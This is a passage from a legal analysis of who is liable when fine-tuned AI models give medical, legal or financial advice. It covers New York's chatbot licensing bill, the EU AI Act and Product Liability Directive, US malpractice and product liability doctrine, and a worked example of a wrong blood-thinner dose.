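| What it bars | Any substantive response or advice that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it | Knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional |
| Who carries the duty | The "proprietor", who owns, operates or deploys the chatbot | The "operator", who owns, operates or deploys it |
| Who enforces it | Anyone harmed can sue for damages | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
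| Notice that the user is talking to an AI | Required, but no defence | Required, but no defence |
| Developer that only licenses its technology | Excluded | Excluded |

The bill is not law. The Senate sent it back to its Rules Committee on 5 June, the week lawmakers adjourned, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). On 5 August, Gonzalez introduced a nearly identical bill that also covers teachers, and it is in the same committee (New York State Senate, *Senate Bill S10675*). New York bills lapse when the two-year session ends on 31 December, so a sponsor will probably have to reintroduce the proposal in January.

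The bill's list of professions includes medicine, nursing, pharmacy, law, engineering and architecture. It omits financial advisers, who are regulated under other laws, and public accountants, who have their own article in the state's education law, so a chatbot could pose as an accountant without violating the bill.

Perkins Coie asked whether a fine-tuning vendor would count as a proprietor, and the new definition of an operator doesn't settle the question. The answer seems to depend on who runs the chatbot. If the tenancy company gives the charity a file and a licence, and the charity runs the model on its own server, the charity is the operator and the company is an excluded developer. If the company hosts the chat window under the charity's logo, the company operates the chatbot and the charity arguably deploys it, so both could be liable. A base developer that only publishes weights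 is almost certainly outside the bill.

If the charity runs the model, the duty falls on the charity alone, even when the model claims to be an attorney because of the company's training data. The word "knowingly" weakens that duty. The bill presumes that operators know a chatbot can't lawfully practise, but not that they know their own chatbot is claiming to. A charity that never tested the model could say it didn't know, and the company that caused the problem would be exempt. The bill also requires a way to complain through the attorney general's website, and a complaint would at least make the charity aware of the claim.

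A better rule would keep the operator's duty and add a small one for fine-tuners, who would have to test whether the model claims to hold a licence and give the operator the results.

### Free speech and access to advice

The original text drew heavy criticism. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026) that it could stop doctors and lawyers from using AI in their own work, and that it punished chatbots that disclosed they were AI and never claimed a licence. Gonzalez said in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026) that general information and professionals' own use would remain lawful. That may have been the aim, but the original text went much further. The May amendment brought it close to what Gonzalez had described.

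Refusing to accept a disclaimer as a defence also makes more sense now. Under the original text, an honest service could be liable even if it carried an honest notice. The new text makes an operator liable only if its chatbot poses as a professional, and a disclaimer shouldn't excuse that.

Laws against unlicensed legal advice restrict speech, so they also face First Amendment challenges. In 2022 a federal judge let Upsolve, a non-profit, train volunteers who weren't lawyers to advise New Yorkers facing debt-collection suits, finding that the state's ban probably violated their freedom of speech. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2025 and told the judge to apply a more lenient test. It is also unclear whether a chatbot's output counts as speech, and in 2025 a Florida judge declined to say that it does in an early ruling on Character.AI. A ban on false claims to hold a licence should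 survive a First Amendment challenge because the Constitution gives fraud little protection, but a ban on substantive answers would be much more vulnerable.

The argument about access should worry regulators most. Many tenants can't afford a lawyer and are already using chatbots. Kalish cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in over 18 percent of court filings by people without lawyers. Escher and colleagues add that complaints about unlicensed practice come more often from lawyers than from consumers, and that most enforcement officials report few serious injuries in a year. Some of the enthusiasm for these rules may therefore come from lawyers protecting their income. A New York State Bar Association committee backed the original S7263 in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026).

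Escher and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that chatbots leave people better off than no help at all, and they cite evidence that litigants who draft with AI do worse. That evidence is hard to interpret, because people with hopeless cases may be the ones who can't find a lawyer and turn to AI. Their reviewers also compared the chatbots with good legal practice, but for a tenant who can't afford a lawyer, the relevant comparison is a web search or a leaflet. The charity could find out whether the model helps its own users by giving it to half of a group of volunteers and the usual sources to the other half, as Bean and colleagues did with medical scenarios. Lawyers could then grade what each person decided to do.

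### Financial advice

Financial law regulates a model through the firm that uses it. In the United States, anyone in the business of giving advice about securities for pay must generally register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state, and must put clients' interests first. If a registered adviser passes on a fund recommendation that a fine-tuned model wrote, the recommendation counts as the adviser's own. FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, told its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI whether members build it or buy it. The EU's securities regulator said the same year that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them.

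Financial regulation is stronger than the system for lawyers in that regulators can inspect a firm's records and supervision at any time, without waiting for a client to be harmed. They also act against misleading claims, much as the FTC did with DoNotPay. In 2024 two US investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI.

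Several parties fall outside this system. A company that sells a fine-tune to advisers doesn't advise investors itself, so regulators' demands normally reach it only through its customers' contracts. Someone who posts a stock-picking model for free is also outside, because the US definition of an adviser requires payment. It is unclear whether the developer of a general chatbot is in the business of advising on securities. The US Supreme Court held in 1985 that a newsletter offering everyone the same stock tips doesn't need to register, but a chatbot that asks about a person's age and savings before naming a fund looks much less like a newsletter.

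Much of the financial advice people need doesn't involve securities, so the rules on investment advisers don't apply to it. For example, a tenant might ask the charity's model whether to spend her last $800 on rent arrears or a credit card bill, and she could lose her flat if the advice is bad.

### Accountancy and engineering

US states reserve the title of certified public accountant and the signing of audit reports for licensed accountants, but most let anyone prepare tax returns for pay. In 2014, a federal appeals court ruled that the Internal Revenue Service had no power to license tax preparers. Few licensing laws therefore apply to a model fine-tuned for tax work unless it is presented as an accountant.

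Engineering works more like use A. A licensed engineer has to sign the drawings for a bridge or a large building, and remains responsible even if a model did the arithmetic. A homeowner who asks a chatbot whether a wall can be removed has no engineer checking the answer, and may skip the permit application, where an official would otherwise have caught the mistake.

### What the AI Act lists

The EU's AI Act could have filled some of these gaps. Besides regulated products such as medical devices, it covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which focus on decisions that institutions make about people.

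| Field | On the high-risk list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Helping courts, and some out-of-court dispute bodies, to research and interpret facts and law and apply it to a case | A law firm's assistant; a legal chatbot for the public |
| Finance | Judging a person's creditworthiness; risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance | Investment, tax and debt advice; detecting fraud |
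| Accountancy | Nothing specific | Audit and bookkeeping tools |
| Engineering | Safety components in the running of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply | Structural calculations for a house |

A rent tribunal that used the tenancy model to apply the law to disputes would have a high-risk system, unless the model did only minor preparatory work such as sorting documents. A city housing department that used the model to decide who qualifies for housing benefit would also have a high-risk system, because the high-risk list covers access to public benefits. The tenants' charity would not, although it must tell people that they are talking to an AI.

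The reason for this choice is that a tribunal's decision binds the tenant, whereas nobody has to follow a chatbot's advice. But a judge can check the model's reading of a statute and a tenant usually can't, so the Act requires logs, testing and human oversight where an expert reads the answer, and little more than a notice where no expert does. The Act avoids this gap for medical devices because it follows device law there and covers tools for patients.

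The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the areas already on it. Legal chatbots for the public might fit under the administration of justice. Tax and accountancy advice doesn't clearly fit any listed area, so adding it would probably take new legislation.

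## Working out who is responsible when the model fails

A licensing board can shut down a service and a device regulator can order a recall, but neither compensates the patient. She has to bring a claim for that, and several parties contributed to the answer she received.

Suppose the clinics' model makes the mistake in Xu's apixaban scenario, recommending 5 mg of the blood thinner twice a day for an 82-year-old woman whose label dose is 2.5 mg. In use A, her doctor accepts the recommendation and prescribes it. In use B, her doctor has already lowered the dose, but she asks the patient chat from home whether she can finish her old 5 mg tablets, and the model answers that she can. In both cases, she has a brain bleed a month later.

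### Proving that the dose caused the bleed

Blood thinners cause some bleeds at the correct dose, so every defendant will argue that she would have had hers anyway. Suppose that 4 in 100 patients like her have a serious bleed in a year on 2.5 mg, and 6 in 100 on 5 mg (both figures are invented). The share of bleeds on the higher dose that the extra drug causes is

(6 − 4) / 6 = 1/3

An American civil court asks whether the error more likely than not caused the injury. A one-third probability is too low, so on these figures alone she would lose, even if everyone agreed that the dose was wrong. The probability exceeds one half only when an error more than doubles the risk of injury. Evidence about her own body, such as a blood test showing far too much of the drug, could raise it above one half.

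She also has to show that the answer changed what happened. In use A, the company will ask whether the doctor would have prescribed 5 mg without the software. In use B, the link is easier to show only if someone kept the log, because she told the chat what she was about to do.

### Europe's rules from 9 December 2026

Claims against makers in the European Union will come under the Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It makes a manufacturer liable for injuries that its defective product causes, however careful the manufacturer was. Under the 1985 law it replaces, lawyers could argue about whether software was a product. The new definition includes software, whether it runs on the customer's server or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

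The directive originally covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A recent correction changed that to after 8 December, according to the law firm Reed Smith's guide *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A model that the clinics bought in November stays under the old rules, but substantial retraining later would make it a new product.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts consider its intended and foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users and its compliance with safety law. Warnings can't make a dangerous product safe, so a line under the chat window about possible errors won't protect the company. But a better product on the market doesn't make an older one defective, so the patient doesn't win merely because a newer model would have got the dose right.

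The company might argue that a wrong dose is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument under the old law in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and the court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. But the clinics' model works out an answer from one patient's details, and the directive names AI systems as software that can cause damage when it runs. The argument may be stronger for the base developer, which published a file of numbers. The directive excludes "the mere source code of software" and doesn't mention model weights.

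### When a court presumes the defect

The patient normally has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. But the court must presume the defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to hand over;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, for example because it keeps no log where the law requires one;
- an obvious malfunction caused the injury during ordinary use.

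Once the patient has established the defect, the court must also presume that it caused the injury if that kind of injury is typical of the defect. Too much blood thinner typically causes bleeding, so the company would have to raise the one-third calculation. The company might succeed, because a defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and she doesn't have to explain how an AI system works.

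The patient may still have trouble getting the log. Defendants must disclose evidence at their disposal, but the directive leaves evidence held by others to national law. Since the model runs on the network's server, the company might truthfully answer that it has no record of the conversation. The patient generally has three years to sue once she knows about the injury, the defect and whom to hold liable, but a hospital like Bonn's deletes its chats after 30 days, so she may need her own screenshot as evidence.

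### Who counts as a manufacturer in Europe

The company is a manufacturer in both uses. In use A it will blame the doctor, who could have read the label, but a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient when someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. The company can pay her in full and then try to recover a share from the doctor or the network under national law. The patient's own carelessness can reduce the award, so in use B the company will stress that her doctor had told her to take less.

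The company might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That is hard to argue for a language model, since researchers have documented these models' errors for years. According to Reed Smith, Finland doesn't allow this defence.

A clinic network that runs the model as supplied is not normally a manufacturer. It becomes one if it substantially modifies the product and puts it back into use, much as it would become a provider under Article 25 of the AI Act. Product safety law defines which modifications are substantial. Where that law sets no test, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer hadn't assessed, and must also affect the danger the product poses. Retraining the model on the network's own records could qualify, as could opening a doctors' tool to patients.

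The modifier is not liable if it proves that the defect is in a part it didn't change. This rule works well for a machine with a new motor, but every answer from a retrained language model depends on all its parameters, including the frozen ones. The network that retrained the model would therefore have to test the company's original version. If that version also gave 5 mg for this patient in repeated runs, the network would have a reasonable defence.

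The directive treats anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, and it covers products first used in providing a publicly funded service. A hospital that fine-tunes a model under the MDR's in-house exemption can avoid review by a notified body, but its patients can probably still claim under the directive.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a tenant who loses money because of bad advice from a legal fine-tune has to claim under other law.

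### When the base model was free

The European Union's product liability directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting such software on an open repository doesn't by itself count as putting it on the market, so the directive doesn't cover a university that publishes weights non-commercially under an open licence. If a company builds those weights into its product, the company is liable for defects in the weights as well as in the rest of the product, and the patient has no claim under the directive against the university.

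Commercial base developers can't count on the open-source exemption. Supplying a product for free is still commercial if it happens in the course of business. So is supplying software in exchange for personal data, unless the data is used only to improve the software's security or compatibility. A company that gives away a model to attract developers to its paid services is arguably doing business. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, takes a similar view of free tools on a firm's website, though with some doubt. Some model licences also restrict use, which may rule out the exemption because the directive describes open-source software as something that users can freely use, modify and redistribute.

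If the exemption fails, the base developer may be liable as the maker of a defective component, in which case the patient can claim the full amount from either firm. The base developer would answer that the fault lies in the design of the finished product, for example in the company's training examples or its failure to look up drug labels. The before-and-after test could settle this. If the base model recommends 2.5 mg and the fine-tuned model recommends 5 mg, the fine-tuning probably caused the error.

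### Which countries are ready

National parliaments had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. Reed Smith surveyed all 27 countries in August and found that only three had finished. Januschewsky covers later developments in Germany and Austria.

| Country | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| Hungary, Lithuania, Croatia | Finished by July 2026 |
| Germany | Parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October |
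| Netherlands, Slovakia | Bills before parliament in August |
| Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Poland, Slovenia, Sweden | Drafts in August |
| Austria | Ministry draft, but no government bill by 4 December |
| Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania | First steps in August |
| Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain | No known public progress in August |

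If a country misses the deadline for implementing a directive, a patient there can't normally enforce it directly against a private company, though she might be able to rely on it directly against a public hospital. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and she may have a claim against the state for the delay. Even in Germany, courts still have to settle when a software error justifies damages (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

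### European claims that still depend on fault

The directive doesn't help the patient against the doctor, or against a network that runs a certified tool as supplied, so she has to prove carelessness under national law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have helped claimants in such cases obtain evidence and link a defendant's fault to the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

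Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over reviving AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and Greens want AI firms to be liable like other manufacturers. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act regulates providers and deployers and doesn't pay damages to patients. The new Product Liability Directive does much of what the Socialists and Greens ask for where someone is physically injured. The remaining gap is narrower. A patient harmed by a deployer's carelessness has to prove it without seeing how the deployer chose, tested or supervised the tool.

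### An American claim over the doctor's prescription

The United States has no equivalent of the directive, and most of these claims fall under state law. In use A the obvious claim is malpractice. The patient must show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonably careful doctor would have, and so caused her injury. She usually needs another doctor to testify as an expert. The apixaban case would be hard to defend, because the patient met all of the label's conditions for the lower dose. The software's recommendation does not excuse the mistake. The network will normally be liable for doctors it employs, and might also be liable for choosing a tool carelessly or leaving doctors no time to check it.

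Her claim against the company is for product liability, based on a defective design or an inadequate warning. She first has to persuade the court that the model is a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the contents of a mushroom encyclopedia were not a product, in a case brought by two readers who needed liver transplants after relying on it. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over Character.AI to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

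Her lawyer would therefore do better to challenge the design than the sentence containing the dose. In many states, she would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. An obvious alternative here is to fetch the drug's label and display it beside the answer. She can also sue for ordinary negligence, which doesn't require the model to be a product.

### The doctor as an informed go-between

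The company's best American defence in use A is the learned intermediary doctrine, borrowed from drug law. In most states, the maker of a prescription drug or device meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who knows the patient and can weigh the risks. The company would argue that it told doctors to check every dose, and that this doctor didn't.

The learned intermediary defence depends on how much the doctor knew. A doctor learns almost nothing from a warning that "AI can make mistakes". If the company's own tests had shown that the model often overlooked dose reductions for elderly patients, an adequate warning would have mentioned it. The defence applies to claims about warnings, so the patient can still argue that the design was defective. A doctor who can't see the basis for a recommendation is also hardly an informed intermediary. The features that keep software within FDA's exemption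 for decision support, especially a visible source for each answer, would therefore strengthen this defence.

In use B nobody stands between the model and the patient, so the defence largely disappears. The company has to warn the patient directly, in words she will understand. She would also sue the network, which offered the chat to its own patients much as it might offer a nurse's telephone line. She would ask what the network tested, which messages went to a nurse, and whether anyone read the logs.

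Federal law blocks many state claims over medical devices that went through FDA premarket approval, but generally not over devices cleared through a 510(k). Software outside FDA's authority gets no such protection. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The base developer has the strongest defense. American courts rarely hold a component supplier liable unless the component was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in designing the finished product. This rule fits well when the company downloaded a general model with thousands of harmless uses and had no contact with its developer. It fits less well if the developer promoted the model for building clinical tools, and still less if the developer's engineers helped the company.

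### The 2026 suits against OpenAI

Patients have begun to test some of these theories in lawsuits over ChatGPT. On 22 July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). He also alleges that OpenAI put user engagement and profit ahead of safety, and that the chatbot went beyond giving information and practised medicine without a licence. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals.

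CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes another suit, in which a man alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health. A third suit concerns a death from epilepsy. All of these are allegations, and the Winters account dates from the day of filing, so it covers only the opening positions. Pennsylvania made a similar claim of unlicensed practice against Character Technologies, but it asked only for an order to stop. A plaintiff who wants damages also has to prove that the advice caused the harm.

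Winters will have to show that he would have gone to a doctor sooner and that going sooner would have led to a better outcome. He would have to show the same things if he had used the clinics' patient chat. But OpenAI runs its own model, so it is easy to identify as the party responsible for the service, and it can afford to pay damages. When a patient's answer came from a downloaded fine-tune, the responsible party may be hard to identify and unable to pay.

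### When nobody can pay

Suppose a volunteer made the model that advised her, posted it for free and never earned anything from it. In Europe, the open-source exemption would rule out a claim under the directive. In the United States, strict product liability generally applies only to people in the business of selling. If she could find the volunteer, she could still try to prove negligence, but a judgment against someone with no money or insurance would be worth little.

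If a clinic had put the volunteer's model into service, a patient could claim against the clinic, which in Europe might count as the manufacturer. A patient who ran the model on her own laptop is in the worst position, because everyone else in the chain can say they never offered her medical advice.

A small company can leave patients in nearly the same position, because a model repeats its mistakes across patients. If the clinics' model gives the same wrong dose to five patients who each win €400,000, the company owes €2 million. If it has €100,000 left for them, each gets €20,000, or 5% of the award. If it also had €1 million of insurance, each would get €220,000.

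The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the device's risk and the size of the firm. A company that skips certification probably lacks this cover too. If no liable party can pay, the Product Liability Directive allows member states to use existing compensation schemes or create new ones, but doesn't require them to.

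The exemption for free software is still reasonable. Volunteers would probably stop publishing if every download might lead to a lawsuit, and whoever puts a model in front of patients is better placed to test and insure it. But the exemption works only if that party can pay damages. The network should ask for proof of the company's insurance before it signs, since it may otherwise be the only defendant able to pay.

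### What licences and notices shift

Developers of open models use their licences to try to shift all of this risk to downstream users. Qwen3 comes under the Apache 2.0 licence, which supplies the model "without warranties or conditions of any kind" and provides that contributors won't be "liable to You for damages". DeepSeek-R1 comes under the MIT licence, which supplies it "as is". Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 also requires users to "indemnify and hold harmless Meta" against third-party claims arising from their use or distribution of the model. Meta's acceptable use policy for the model forbids the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession", so a patient chat that breaks a state's licensing law may also breach the contract.

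These clauses bind the company that accepted them, but the patient never agreed to them, and the Apache license defines "You" as the licensee. In Europe, no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person under the directive. American courts are also reluctant to enforce such limits against patients. In 1963, California's highest court threw out a release that a hospital had made a patient sign on admission, so a waiver that patients click before chatting probably won't protect the network much.

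The clauses matter a great deal between businesses. If a European court made Meta pay a patient for an error in a Llama-based product, Meta could demand the money back from the fine-tuner, but could recover only as much as the fine-tuner had. Under the directive, a manufacturer that builds a small software maker's software into its product can also agree not to seek repayment from that software maker if the software is defective.

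"Not for clinical use" notices can matter legally, mostly in dividing responsibility among the parties in the supply chain. Google wrote in the model card for the first MedGemma that its outputs were "not intended to directly inform clinical diagnosis". If a company ignored that and connected the model directly to a patient chat, Google would have a good defense against a claim. The patient's lawyer could also use the notice against the company, as evidence that it knew the base model wasn't ready for that use.

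The notice protects a company much less when it is on the company's own product. Courts look at foreseeable use, and clinics that buy a clinical model will foreseeably use it for advice on patients. The notice could even hurt the company, because it shows that the company recognised the danger and sold the product anyway.

### Whether developers or clinicians should answer

Provider groups told FDA in October 2026 that developers should be responsible for generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them, Vaidya reports. The AHA, which represents hospitals, had already asked FDA for standards on evaluating vendors' devices after installation. The AMA, the main American doctors' association, wants liability divided appropriately and supports limits on what physicians owe for "AI errors and performance issues".

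CTA, a trade association for the technology industry, had already noted that few protocols establish who should monitor generative AI tools once a clinic has them, or how, and had asked FDA to avoid burdensome mandates. A fine-tuner in the company's position has a more specific complaint, which is that it can't see the patient or the log and can't make a doctor open the link beside the answer.

Some people want clinicians to stay responsible because the patient needs one identifiable person who made the decision. Maine's rules for mental health professionals take this approach, and much of the medical profession's own argument supports it. In its August 2026 framework, the AMA insists that doctors remain central to care and that AI can't replace them (Axios, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). If doctors claim the final judgment, it is awkward for them to disclaim responsibility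 for the consequences, except where they couldn't really have made the judgment themselves. The AMA seems to recognize this, since its delegates adopted a policy in June to seek standards for the evidence behind AI recommendations (Physicians Practice, 2026).

The disagreement is largely about who can catch an error with the least effort. If the network has 200 doctors who each ask the model ten dosing questions a day, and checking a label takes 30 seconds, the checks take about 17 hours of doctors' time every day. The company could test the model once against every adjustment rule on the labels of common drugs, and add a label lookup for all its customers. So it should bear the cost of errors that recur across patients, like a missed rule about age and weight. But the company can't know that a particular patient lost 6 kg last month, and the doctor can, so the doctor should be responsible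 for the facts of the case. The doctor should also be responsible for accepting advice that contradicts a source on the screen, and the network for giving doctors no time to read that source.

This division fails in use B because no clinician checks anything. The company and the network should share the loss there and agree on the split in their contract before the service opens.

Digital Health Insights notes that the FDA's idea of comparing a device with an average clinician could complicate the argument. A company whose model matched the median doctor's error rate would say that it had met the standard. But malpractice liability depends on whether a doctor treated a particular patient carefully, and liability under European law depends on what safety the public can expect. A good average error rate settles neither question, though it might help the company persuade a jury that its design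 was reasonable.

The table assigns responsibility for the apixaban error in the invented case. The last two columns are judgments about how courts would probably apply rules they have hardly tested on language models.

| Party | Main duty | Likely liability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Describe the model and its known faults honestly | Low in the US; in the EU, possibly joint liability if the release was commercial | No claim under the EU directive if the release was open source and non-commercial |
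| Hosting site | Follow general platform law | Very low while it only stores the file | Nobody checks whether a posted model is safe for patients |
| Company (fine-tuner) | Test, certify where required, warn, and correct faults | High in the EU for both uses; in the US, high in use B and shared with the doctor in use A | It may have no money or insurance |
| Clinic network (deployer) | Choose and supervise the tool, keep logs, allow time for checks | In use A, mainly through its doctors; high in use B | An EU patient must prove fault if the network runs a certified tool as supplied |
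| Doctor | Check the dose and decide | High in use A; little in use B unless supervising the service | Can't check an answer that shows no source |
| Patient | Follow instructions she has understood | May lose part of the award in use B | Can't see the logs or the test results |
| Volunteer who posts a free fine-tune | Very few specific duties | Low, and hard to collect | An injured user at home may get nothing |
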